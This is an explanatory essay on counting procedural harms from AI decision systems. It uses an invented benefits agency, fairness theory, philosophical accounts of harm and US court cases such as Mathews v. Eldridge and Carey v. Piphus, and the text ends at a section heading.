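# Counting procedural harms from AI when no single outcome is visibly wrong

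## Unfair treatment that leaves no visibly bad result

A procedural harm is a setback or wrong that a person suffers from how an organisation reaches or delivers a decision, rather than from a bad decision itself. Lawyers and psychologists studied such harms long before computers made decisions about people. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because agencies, employers, banks and websites now use AI systems to refuse, rank and answer very large numbers of people, while most checks on those systems cover only results.

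A benefits agency might use an AI system to decide claims and refuse 20,000 of them a year. An official who reviewed any one refusal would find the decision defensible because, for example, the claimant's income was close to the limit or a document was missing. But some of the refusal letters would give reasons the claimants could not understand, and some would not mention the right to appeal.

### A wrong result and an unfair process

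One of the agency's claimants, a cleaner, was entitled to the benefit, but the system counted one month of her wages twice and refused her claim. The refusal looked plausible, and nobody rechecked it. The wrong outcome remains undetected, but a careful second reading of the file would expose the mistake.

A retired driver has savings above the legal limit, so the agency was right to refuse his claim. But it gave him only a numerical code as the reason and did not tell him he could appeal. Checking the decision's accuracy will not reveal this unfair treatment, because an auditor who recalculates the claim will get the same answer.

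The two problems also make each other worse. If the cleaner's letter didn't mention her right to appeal either, she lost her best chance of getting the mistake corrected. The agency was most likely to hear about the mistake through an appeal, so bad notices can make a system's error record look better than it is.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same distinction for hiring. An AI system may recommend applicants from every group in equal proportion and still give none of them a way to correct a result. Conversely, an open and friendly process does not excuse years of poor outcomes for one group. The paper adds a further layer, structure, which covers who sets a system's objectives and who has a voice in building it. Structure matters, but it is a fact about an institution, so it is hard to see how anyone would count it person by person.

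Standard fairness metrics in machine learning mostly miss the driver's case. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* that these metrics concentrate on outcomes. Demographic parity, one of the best known, compares two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The agency could make those rates equal and still send the same letters. People can also be treated unequally when they receive the same decision. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their protected group, such as race or sex. Both get the loan, but the model's explanations show debt counting more heavily against one applicant and income counting more in favour of the other.

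A real dispute over food aid in Missouri, *Holmes v. Knodell*, resembles the invented agency. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) describe it in *Due Process on Hold*. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by ringing a state call centre, and the lines were so congested that some plaintiffs rang ten or twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, meaning that the state refused people because they had missed an interview, not because it had found them ineligible. Each denial was in order when considered alone, since the applicant had not done the interview. But the judge found that the state had violated procedural due process, the American constitutional rule that the state must follow fair procedures before it deprives someone of property, which includes welfare benefits.

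The result, which Daw and colleagues call "emergent arbitrariness", arose from the interaction of a phone system, a staff shortage and the number of people calling. No AI model decided those claims, and no faulty rule caused the result. An agency that buys a well-tested model can produce the same kind of arbitrariness if nobody examines what surrounds the model.

### Three forms

Unequal access means that some people get worse service, more refusals or more obstacles than others with the same request or claim. Suppose a bank's chatbot fully answers a question about overdraft fees from a customer who writes fluent English, but sends a customer who asks the same question in halting English to a general help page. Neither reply is false, and neither customer sees the other's. A uniform rule can have a similar effect. The Missouri callers all waited in the same queue, but an hour on hold was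 a bigger obstacle for any who paid for their phone by the minute.

Unexplained steering means directing a person's choices or options without telling them that it is happening or why. Recommendation and ranking systems are common examples. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports discussions with participants from Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers they choose. The participants questioned how far the site should influence which loans get funded. It could order loans by, for example, the time left to raise the money, or let lenders sort the loans themselves. It could also show a wide range of loans, or a narrower set based on a lender's past activity. The researchers call this dilemma "Playing God" versus "Playing the Market". Every list needs some order, so ordering alone is hardly unfair. It becomes unfair when the site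 chooses the order for a purpose that lenders have no way of knowing. The steering also affects borrowers who never see the list, since those far down it may go unfunded.

A lost chance to contest means that a person can't challenge a decision because they lack notice, reasons or a working way to appeal. Job applications are the clearest example. According to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, automated systems now reject many applicants before any human reads their applications. They cite a survey in which 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly. A candidate rejected at that stage usually has no one to appeal to.

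Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose repeatedly between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. Offering human re-review after a rejection made a system about 16 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and this effect did not grow as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%. The results suggest that people want an appeal for more than correcting mistakes, although these were stated choices about imaginary employers, and the descriptions did not say how well the re-review worked.

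Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) states that people must know that they can contest a decision and how to do it. That requires notice in plain language, clear eligibility and easy filing, so an appeal form somewhere on a website is not enough. By this test, the driver had no appeal in practice, even if the law gave him one.

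### Where the safeguards come from

A procedural safeguard is a feature of fair process owed to a person. The safeguards that recur in work on AI are notice, reasons, a hearing, consistent treatment and a route to correction. They come from more than one tradition; Colquitt (2012) traces the psychological one in *Organizational Justice*. In 1975 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that parties to a legal dispute regard a procedure as fair when they can voice their concerns to try to influence the result. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, writing about how organisations share out resources, expanded this condition into six rules. The definitions below follow *Being a Fair Neighbor*, a study of how residents judge the airports near them, and the example breaches are invented.

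| Leventhal's rule | What it asks of a procedure | A breach at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Apply the same procedure to everyone, at all times | Claimants with matching files get letters of very different quality |
| Bias suppression | Keep the decision-maker's self-interest out of it | Managers tighten the system's threshold when the budget runs short |
| Accuracy | Decide on correct and appropriate information | The system counts a month's wages twice |
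| Correctability | Leave a way to revise mistaken decisions | The letter omits the right to appeal |
| Representativeness | Take in the concerns of all affected parties at each stage | Nobody consults disabled claimants before the online form goes live |
| Ethicality | Keep to basic ethical and moral standards | A chatbot exaggerates the penalties for mistakes to discourage claims |

Some evidence supports using all of Leventhal's criteria rather than voice alone. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma*, a review of social justice research for airports, cites a meta-analysis in which the combined criteria predicted perceived fairness better than process control, the psychologists' term for voice. But both this finding and Leventhal's own claim concern which procedures people view as fair, so establishing what an agency owes anyone takes a further argument.

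None of the six rules plainly requires decision-makers to give reasons. In Colquitt's history, that demand came later, when Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued in 1986, from research on recruitment, that people also judge whether authorities justify their decisions honestly. Jerald Greenberg later named this part of fairness informational justice. Notice has a firmer basis in law, since American due process typically requires notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) combines the two demands for public agencies: people must understand the grounds of a decision and have a meaningful opportunity to contest it. The article gives a fairly hopeful account of how AI could help with both, by making decisions easier to understand and appeals easier to bring. Unexplained steering fits Leventhal's rules least well. His ethicality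 rule covers it only loosely, and the later idea of truthful explanation covers it rather better.

Computer scientists often use "procedural fairness" more narrowly, to mean that a model's internal logic treats similar people alike. This definition covers consistency and part of bias suppression, but not the letter people receive, the phone line they can call or the appeals process.

### Defects and harms

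A procedural defect is an observable failure to provide a safeguard in a particular case, whatever the outcome. The procedural harm is what the person suffers as a result. An auditor can establish the defect from the agency's records, for example by checking whether a decision letter mentions the right to appeal. But the harm depends on facts about the claimant that the agency may never learn.

The cleaner's letter clearly harmed her, since she would have appealed and won. The driver's letter had the same defect, but he would have lost any appeal, and perhaps he threw the letter away unread. Philosophers disagree about whether he was also harmed simply because a public body refused him without an intelligible reason, and the size of any count depends heavily on the answer. Counting every defect as a harm gives a much larger number than counting only claimants who would have won, and the second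 method also requires knowing how appeals that nobody brought would have ended.

### What a count needs

Any count needs a unit, a numerator and a denominator. The unit is what is being counted, such as a person, decision, letter or conversation. The numerator is the number of units that had the defect or suffered the harm, and the denominator is the number that could have.

The Missouri figures show how easy it is to confuse denominators. Daw and colleagues say in one place that procedural denials reached 50% of all denials, and in another that the state denied 50% of all applicants in one month of 2023 for not completing the interview. The second would be far worse, because applicants include everyone the state approved. The researchers also report that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. One applicant can make many of those calls, so the figure does not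 give the share of people who gave up.

The denominator is usually called exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Without it, raw totals cannot be meaningfully compared. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a fleet of self-driving cars that covers more miles will have more crashes even if it is no more dangerous, and that because severe crashes are rare, a convincing comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing out the question before counting, specifying the subjects at risk, what exposes them, the countable event and the period. The agency's question might be "Among claimants whom the agency refuses, how many per year receive a letter that does not mention the appeal?"

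Complaints are a poor substitute for that numerator. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts mix up exposure, the frequency of harm and the readiness of people to report it. As a rough identity,

reports received = exposure × share of exposed people harmed × reporting rate,

where the reporting rate is the share of affected people who file a report or complaint. If complaints to the agency double, it may have refused twice as many claims, or its letters may have got worse, or a newspaper may have told readers where to write.

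For procedural harms the last factor is likely to be very small, because people report what they can see. A claimant who has never heard of the appeal does not know that the letter leaves anything out, the bank's customer sees only one chat, and the Kiva lender sees only one ordering of the loans. The problem is worse at the agency, because an appeal is one of the main ways a complaint reaches anybody, and the defective letter hides it. Complaints could even rise after an improvement, once people learn of their rights from the letters.

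Official checks do not necessarily fill the gap. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whose study of American disability benefits Daw and colleagues draw on, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Federal reviewers of food aid sample case files at random, but they look for payments that were too high or too low, and do not look as closely for eligible households that never got through the process. Public databases of AI incidents (events in which an AI system leads to harm, though definitions vary) rely heavily on news stories, so they tend to miss chronic, diffuse harms. The agency's letters cause a continuing low-level harm to many people, with no single event for a journalist to report.

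### The kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can help decide whether the driver should be counted at all, but not how many people are in the same position. Court judgments and regulators' orders show which defects are treated as serious under a legal system and sometimes put a figure on them, but they cover only disputes that somebody brought. Incident records establish that a kind of harm has occurred and that someone noticed it, so an empty database is weak evidence that no harm has occurred.

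Experiments can detect unfair treatment before anyone complains. In a paired test, a researcher sends a system two requests that differ only in one trait of the person asking. A consistent difference in the replies is direct evidence of unequal access. Because this only measures how the system behaves under test, researchers also need usage figures to estimate how many people encountered that behaviour. Other tests examine a model's reasons, to find cases like the two borrowers, who received the same decision but possibly on different grounds. Related work looks for arbitrary decisions, which would have gone the other way under an equally accurate model or on a repeated run, with no reason for the difference.

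Studies of people can show which safeguards they value and whether they notice a missing one, which gives some indication of how often they would report a defect. These studies are a less reliable guide to how often defects occur, since a polite letter may satisfy someone who has lost a right. An organisation's own records come closest to giving a proper rate because they include the total number of cases. Even in those records, the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, covers only claimants who knew they could appeal, and the agency would learn more about the rest from a random sample of the letters. Statistical pooling of individual reports might reveal a pattern that no single complainant could see, if enough of them wrote in.

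## Arguments over whether an unfair process is itself a harm

The invented benefits agency made the right decision about the retired driver but sent him a useless letter. Whether the letter harmed him depends partly on how a fair process relates to a right result. John Rawls gave the standard account of that relation in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he described perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice.

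### Rawls's three kinds

Procedural justice is perfect when there is an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that guarantees it. In Rawls's example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, so each gets at least half by their own estimate. Procedural justice is imperfect when the standard exists but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but a court that follows every rule will still sometimes reach the wrong verdict. In pure procedural justice there is no independent standard. Nobody deserves to win a lottery, so whoever wins is a fair winner, provided the organisers actually followed the procedure.

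Welfare benefits are a clear case of imperfect procedural justice. The law sets limits on income and savings, so a claim normally has a right answer, but officials and software work from incomplete files.

Lending looks like a trial because the bank is trying to predict whether an applicant would repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Equally accurate models may disagree about an applicant near the cut-off, and the bank then has little besides its own procedure to justify choosing one answer over the other.

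Whether a chatbot's reply can be checked against a single correct answer depends on the question. If a customer asks about an overdraft fee, the correct answer is what the bank charges, and any other figure is wrong. But a customer who wants help wording a complaint could get any of a dozen acceptable replies, and no auditor could point to the one the customer should have had. This isn't quite pure procedural justice, because a careless reply is still bad even if the chatbot produced it in the usual way. The order of loans on Kiva's website is closer to the lottery.

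If the organisers of a lottery leave a hundred tickets out of the drum, the draw is unfair to everyone holding one of those tickets, even though none of them can show that they would have won. An inspector who looked only at the result would find nothing wrong. The driver's case is harder, because there was an independent standard and the agency met it.

### Process as a means and process as something owed

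On the instrumental view, reasons, hearings and appeals are worth having only because they improve results. American constitutional law leans this way. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over stopping a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing, the Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. Put crudely,

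value of a safeguard = (fall in the probability of error × cost of an error) − cost of the safeguard.

The first term is large for the cleaner, whose wages the system counted twice, and zero for the driver, because there was no error to prevent.

An instrumentalist can still say why the agency should have sent the driver a letter with reasons for its refusal. The agency can't tell in advance which refusals are mistaken, so it has to explain them all. But this argument justifies the rule without showing that breaking it harmed the driver. Reasons could also have helped him later, because if he had known that his savings were the obstacle, he could have claimed again once they fell below the limit. On that account, though, he is harmed only if his savings do fall that far.

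The main alternative is the dignity view. Jerry Mashaw, the scholar of disability benefits, set out a "dignitary theory" of due process in a 1981 article. He was concerned with how to justify administrators' discretion over other people's lives. On a dignity view, accurate results are not enough. An official who refuses someone without an intelligible reason fails to treat them as a person who could understand the decision and answer it. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe argued similarly that treating someone as a person rather than a thing means at least consulting them about their own case. By this reasoning, the agency wronged the driver even though it was right about his savings.

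The job seekers who wanted human re-review seem to have cared about process for its own sake, but a dignity theorist's argument doesn't depend on such feelings. On that view, the driver is wronged even if he doesn't feel slighted or hasn't read the letter, just as neighbours wrong someone by spying on them, even if they are never caught.

The dignity view has more trouble saying which safeguards dignity requires. Nobody thinks a bank insults a customer when its chatbot quotes a fee without a hearing. Hearings also cost money that an agency could pay out in benefits, and an appeal to dignity doesn't settle how much should go to each. The choice of safeguards has to rest on something else, such as the law, the stakes for the person or what the organisation has promised. Another difficulty is that no official decided to slight the driver, so his complaint has to be that the agency set up a process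 in which nobody was answerable to him. That complaint is reasonable, though weaker than one against an official who declined in person to explain a decision.

### What would have happened otherwise

One of the leading philosophical accounts of harm has no place for the driver at all. Hanna, in *Harm*, states this counterfactual comparative account as follows: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event. If W is how well the person's life goes,

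harm = W(without the event) − W(with the event),

and the event is harmful when the difference is positive.

The event here has to be the defective letter, since the refusal itself was correct. In the closest world where the agency sends a proper letter, the driver is still refused and would still lose an appeal, so the difference is zero. It could even be negative, because a proper letter might have led him to spend a fortnight on a hopeless appeal, in which case the defect left him slightly better off. For the cleaner, the difference is the benefit she would have won on appeal.

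Suppose 5,000 of the agency's 20,000 refusal letters don't mention the right to appeal. Of those 5,000 refusals, 500 are mistaken, and 200 of the people wrongly refused would have appealed and won if they had known how. On the counterfactual account, the omission harmed about 200 people, setting aside smaller losses such as worry, while a dignity theorist would count all 5,000 recipients. Better data won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides can agree on every fact about the letters.

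*What it means for an event to harm* gives a softer version of the account, on which an event harms someone "pro tanto" (as far as it goes) if they would have been better off in some respect without it. Understanding why the state refused you might be such a respect, but only if understanding is part of a good life in itself, which an instrumentalist will not accept. Changing the baseline doesn't help either. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, notes that the legal philosopher Stephen Perry prefers to ask whether a person is worse off than before. The driver is no worse off in this respect, because he had no explanation before the letter came either.

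Alastair Norcross doubts that any act really harms anyone, because we can say only that an act leads to a worse world than one alternative and a better world than another. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) defends the standard account against him. Either way, anyone counting harms has to state what each act is being compared with. The driver's letter looks worse than one that explains the savings limit, but it is better than no letter.

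The counterfactual account also has trouble with omissions, such as a failure to give notice. In a stock example, Batman doesn't give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but it would be strange to say Batman harmed him. The cleaner's case is different because the agency owed her the notice. So even someone who wants to count only real losses must first decide what organisations owe people.

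Duplicate defects cause another difficulty. Suppose the cleaner's letter doesn't mention the appeal and the appeals office never answers its phone. She would still get no appeal if only one fault were fixed, so neither fault by itself made her worse off. Some philosophers reply that the two faults harmed her together, though others doubt that current versions of this idea work. If investigators test defects one at a time, their incident records will show fewer harms at an agency with two broken safeguards than at an agency with one.

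### Wronging someone without harming them

The simplest reply on the driver's behalf is that the agency wronged him without harming him. Joel Feinberg, whose definitions most of this literature borrows, took a harm to be a setback to a person's legitimate interests, and held that one person wrongs another when their indefensible conduct violates the other's right. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines Beth driving home drunk and narrowly missing Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. He thinks it plausible that Beth wrongs Adam but denies that the risk itself harms him. The driver in the agency's case is in much the same position as Adam.

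This reply has drawbacks. As Rowe observes, many people believe that a victim is owed compensation only if they were also harmed, and American courts may award only a token sum for a denied hearing. A database that records only harms would have no entry for the driver.

Placani tries to connect wrongs with harms. She argues that some ways of putting people at risk deny their moral status and so set back their interest in dignity, which makes these wrongs harms in Feinberg's sense too. Her argument covers only people who intend the harm they risk, so it doesn't apply to an agency with a badly drafted letter template. It comes closer to covering managers who set up a chatbot to frighten people out of valid claims. Rowe objects that if the insult does the harm, the risk adds nothing. This objection doesn't weaken the driver's complaint, which was never about risk.

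### Comparing claimants with each other

John Broome's theory of fairness compares people with one another, rather than comparing what happened with what might have happened. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces its core to "Treat equal claims equally". A claim is a duty owed to the person who would receive some good, as parents owe attention to their children. People should get what they have a claim to, and they should get it in proportion to the strength of their claims. Broome counts only the second requirement as a matter of fairness, so if everybody with an equal claim gets nothing, the treatment is perfectly fair, although it may be wrong for other reasons.

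If the agency sends some refused claimants a full explanation and others only a numerical code, it treats the second group, which includes the driver, unfairly. If it sends everyone a code, that unfairness disappears, and the complaint is then that nobody got the explanation they were owed. An evaluator who measured only the gap between groups would therefore reward the agency for replacing its explanations with codes. The evaluator also has to report the share of letters that give usable reasons.

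Broome doesn't settle what people have claims to. In Piller's example of scarce medical treatment, the young have a stronger claim than the old if the claim is to a reasonably long life, but not if it is simply to medical attention. Similarly, the bank's chatbot replied to the customer with halting English but didn't give an answer the customer could use, so it met the customer's claim only if that claim was simply to a reply.

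The theory also explains why lotteries can be fair. When two people have equal claims and there is only one good to give, drawing lots at least gives them equal chances. Piller calls this second-best, since withholding the good from both would be fairer, though wasteful. A credit model that separates two equally qualified applicants by a quirk of its training gives the loser no chance. If several banks buy the same model, the same applicant loses at each of them. Whether anyone has a claim to a loan from a private bank is a separate question.

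### Lost chances

Another reply is that all 5,000 claimants lost a chance, and that losing a chance is a harm whatever happens next. Philosophers have mostly debated this using cases of physical danger, concentrating on "pure" risks, which never lead to the injury and which the person at risk never learns about. A missing appeal notice usually creates a risk of this kind.

According to Rowe, Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one immediately lowers their welfare. John Oberdiek instead argued from autonomy, on the grounds that people need enough acceptable options to plan their own lives. If Beth lays a trap on a path, for example, Adam loses the option of walking there safely.

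Rowe rejects both arguments. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. Suppose Beth points a six-shooter at Adam and pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that it holds one bullet, when she has actually loaded a blank. On her evidence, there was a one-in-six chance of killing him. But Rowe argues that this probability was only Beth's belief, and her belief can't interfere with Adam's interests.

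Finkelstein relies on objective risk, and Rowe uses a different machine to argue against her view. Beth switches on a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls in a drum, and a gun fires at Adam if number 13 comes out. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth switches the machine on and the outcome is settled once a ball is drawn. But suppose a perfect predictor can tell that number 13 won't come out. Someone who looked after Adam's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, which would be odd if the risk were a real harm.

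Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that an objective probability is what an ideal reasoner would believe if they knew all the relevant facts. Facts outside anyone's mind determine that probability, just as they determine the temperature, and hot weather can make a run unsafe even for someone who hasn't checked a thermometer. If a perfect predictor is certain that number 13 won't come out, the probability was zero and Adam faced no risk, so the example proves nothing about real risks. This seems a good answer to Rowe, but it is a minority position. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, concludes that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases. Zhou defends the idea that unwanted risks can harm in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges that the dominant view is against it.

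Stefánsson's answer weakens the case that the driver was harmed. Of the 5,000 claimants, 200 would have won an appeal, so on average each lost a 4% chance. If frequencies in the whole group determine the risk, the driver lost a 4% chance too. But an ideal reasoner would know about his savings and put his chance at roughly zero. The version of the theory that best survives Rowe's objections therefore again leaves him out of the count of people harmed.

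If 5,000 people each lose a 4% chance of winning an appeal, the expected loss is 200 successful appeals. Counting lost chances spreads that same loss over all 5,000 people, which is useful when nobody can tell which 200 would have won. Adding the lost chances to the lost successful appeals would count the same loss twice.

Oberdiek's point about options applies better to the missing notice than to the revolver, because the omission is a fact about the letter rather than someone's belief, and it kept the driver from making an appeal he could have made. But the appeal would have been hopeless, and it is hard to believe that his autonomy depended on it, so his complaint is better understood as a claim that he was owed an answer.

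### Effects too small to notice

Some procedural defects are so slight that the person affected could not detect them even if shown the evidence. Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the usual test for such defects. In the first version, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. In the second version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as in the first version, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

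Parfit thought the torturers in the second version plainly act wrongly. He argued that even if an act harms nobody on its own, it may be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

The case exposes the mistake of rounding small effects down to zero before adding them. If each effect has size ε, a thousand of them total 1,000ε, but an investigator who rounds first gets zero. Incident reporting makes this mistake if it excludes events below some level of severity before totalling the rest. Someone who writes halting English might get slightly less detailed answers from a bank, a landlord, a clinic and a job site, several times a week for years. None of the four organisations would see anything worth recording, and the pattern would show up only if somebody tracked that person's experience across all of them.

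Parfit's case is easy to apply too widely, though. His small effects all fall on the same victims, and he stipulates that together they cause severe pain. If a million people each wait four seconds longer for a reply, none of them is in that position. Philosophers separately dispute whether enough trivial harms, spread over enough people, can outweigh one grave harm, and many say they can't. So a total of small effects means little without an account of how they are distributed.

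Small effects can also cancel. A thousand disadvantages of size ε add up to 1,000ε. If each effect is instead as likely to help as to hurt, independently of the others, the typical net effect is about √1,000 times ε, or 32ε. An investigator needs many cases to tell whether the effects are consistently harmful or random.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, is concerned with people who may never find out what happened to them, unlike Parfit's victims, who know that they are in pain. She follows Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and includes breaches of a right. A biased facial recognition system causes individual harm when it leads to discrimination against a particular person of colour. The collective harm is the accumulated harm to all the people of colour subjected to it. The system also causes societal harm,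 because everyone, including people whose faces it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Another of Smuha's examples is close to the benefits agency. Officials who lack the knowledge to assess an AI system's output may approve it anyway, especially when they have a backlog, and this weakens the rule of law even for people who never claim anything. The collective harm at the agency is the sum of the harms to individual claimants, so a good count of individual harms already includes it. The societal harm is not such a sum, and adding it to one makes no sense. Smuha suggests monitoring it separately by breaking the rule of law into more concrete elements, as existing international indices do.

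Smuha also explains why people seldom complain. The knowledge gap problem is that AI systems are opaque, so people don't notice the harm or can't prove what caused it. The threshold problem is that someone who does notice may find the harm too small to justify a challenge. Both lower the reporting rate, but clear notice addresses only the first problem and free appeals only the second. She borrows a further remedy from European environmental law, where members of the public can obtain information and challenge decisions without first showing that they were harmed.

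Smuha argues from examples in her article and reports no measurements. Later work repeats her concern more than it tests it. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 papers and listed knowledge gaps, difficulty in perceiving harm and cumulative effects among 50 sources of risk. They did not assess whether any of these was plausible, and they consulted Smuha's article when designing their search. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) makes a related point in *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis of cumulative effects from lawful AI systems that fall outside European Union rules. Such effects count as harms under Smuha's definition only if something lawful can still be "wrongful".

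### A working definition

A definition that fits both the cleaner and the driver might be that a person suffers a procedural harm when an organisation that decides about them, serves them or steers them fails, without a good excuse, to provide a safeguard it owes them. The failure wrongs them by violating their claim to the safeguard, and it may also set back their other interests. It counts as a procedural harm even if a proper process would have produced the same result.

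The definition takes the idea of a setback from Feinberg and uses the counterfactual account to test for one. It also takes from Feinberg the idea of an excuse, which excludes cases such as a letter destroyed in a flood. Broome's notion of a claim gives a reason to count unequal treatment even when each person's treatment would seem acceptable if examined alone. Mashaw adds that people have claims to reasons and a hearing, not just to correct results. The definition follows Parfit in setting no minimum size for a harm. It follows Smuha in counting breached rights as harms, but it omits her societal level because that has no individual victim to count.

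Under this definition, the agency wronged 5,000 people, assuming there were no good excuses, and about 200 of them also lost a benefit they should have had. The cleaner belongs in both figures and the driver only in the first. The two figures should never be added, because the 200 are already among the 5,000.

The definition works poorly for borrowers on Kiva. If the site orders loans for a purpose that it hides from lenders, the lenders have a claim to know it. But a lender who funds one deserving borrower instead of another loses very little, while the borrower at the bottom of the list may get no loan. Unless the site owes borrowers some safeguard of their own, the definition counts only the lenders as harmed.

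## Courts and regulators that have put a number on procedural harm

A court that finds a procedure unlawful has to decide what, if anything, to award the person who went through it. American judges have awarded such people nothing, one dollar, or a fraction of what they might have won. European regulators can fine the organisation instead. These sums are hard to compare because each depends on what the court or regulator chose to count.

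### A hearing before the benefits stop

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and sent him a letter explaining why it considered him no longer disabled and inviting more evidence. Eldridge disputed the letter in writing, and the government ended his benefits anyway. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a hearing, but he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

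In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed private interest, risk of error and government cost, as described earlier, and rejected Eldridge's argument. The majority reasoned that disability decisions depend mostly on doctors' reports, which can be assessed well enough in writing, and that a claimant who eventually won would receive back payments. Winning could take more than a year. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and were sleeping in one bed.

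The two sides also argued over how often the agency was wrong, and their figures ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The 58.6% figure was the reversal rate among claimants who appealed after losing at reconsideration. Dividing all reversals by all denials of benefits gave 12.2%. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, which typically took only two months, and leaving them out gave 3.3%. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence in the file at the time.

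All three figures would also miss the cleaner's mistaken refusal. The two lower rates count every unappealed denial as correct, and the 58.6% figure excludes those denials. The *Mathews* test is for choosing rules for "the generality of cases" and doesn't measure what one person loses when an agency breaks those rules.

### One dollar

Two years later, in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what one person loses when denied a fair procedure. A Chicago principal saw Jarius Piphus, a high-school freshman, passing what looked and smelled like a marijuana cigarette to another student, and the school suspended him for 20 days. Piphus denied it. School officials later met his family to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he had been smoking. Another school suspended Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, for refusing to take off an earring. Both went to court and got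 back into school early, Piphus after eight days and Brisco after 17.

The trial judge found that the schools had violated due process but awarded no damages, because the students had offered no evidence of their losses. The appeals court held that they deserved substantial damages even if the suspensions were justified, for an injury "inherent in the nature of the wrong". The Supreme Court rejected this position, which is close to the dignity view. It held that if a hearing would have led to the same suspensions, each student could recover at most one dollar, unless he proved that the lack of a hearing had itself caused him distress.

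The justices gave two main reasons for not presuming distress. First, a suspended student may be upset about the suspension rather than the missing hearing. Second, some people feel no distress over a faulty procedure because they don't know about it, and they may learn of it only after hiring a lawyer to challenge the decision itself.

The Court still called the right to due process "absolute", meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the claimant would have won, and cited society's interest in fair procedure as a reason for awarding the dollar. The outcome resembles the two separate figures for the invented agency. If American courts heard claims from all 5,000 people whose letters omitted the appeal, the 200 who would have won could seek the lost benefit. The other 4,800 would get a dollar each without having to prove distress, so their total in nominal damages would equal the number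 of violations in that group.

Such a count would include only people who sued, and few would sue for a dollar if the law didn't also let winning plaintiffs recover their legal fees. The count also depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Carey*, the appeals court required school officials to prove that the students would have been suspended even with a hearing, and the Supreme Court left that requirement in place. When nobody can show what a hearing would have decided, the student is treated under this rule as having lost schooling unjustly, but would get only the dollar if the burden were on the student.

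### Scores that nobody could check

Later due process cases about algorithms mostly ended in orders and settlements rather than a dollar amount for each person. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and it used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. The vendor kept the calculations secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to verify their own scores. The district also would not correct a single faulty score, because every teacher's score depended on the others and a correction meant rerunning the whole analysis. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers if the scores could not be verified.

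In the Houston case, the judge didn't have to find that any particular score was wrong. The natural unit to count is therefore every teacher whose job depended on a score they couldn't check, including teachers with good scores. But the case produced no figure for how many teachers would have kept their jobs if they had been able to check their scores.

Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting disabled people's hours of home care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain such cuts, and in 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of it. Litigation also exposed coding mistakes that affected some people's hours. Counting the people with inadequate notices, those with miscoded files and those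 who lost hours would give three different totals. The defect in how the state announced the rule applies to everyone in the programme.

### A false alert that stayed in the file

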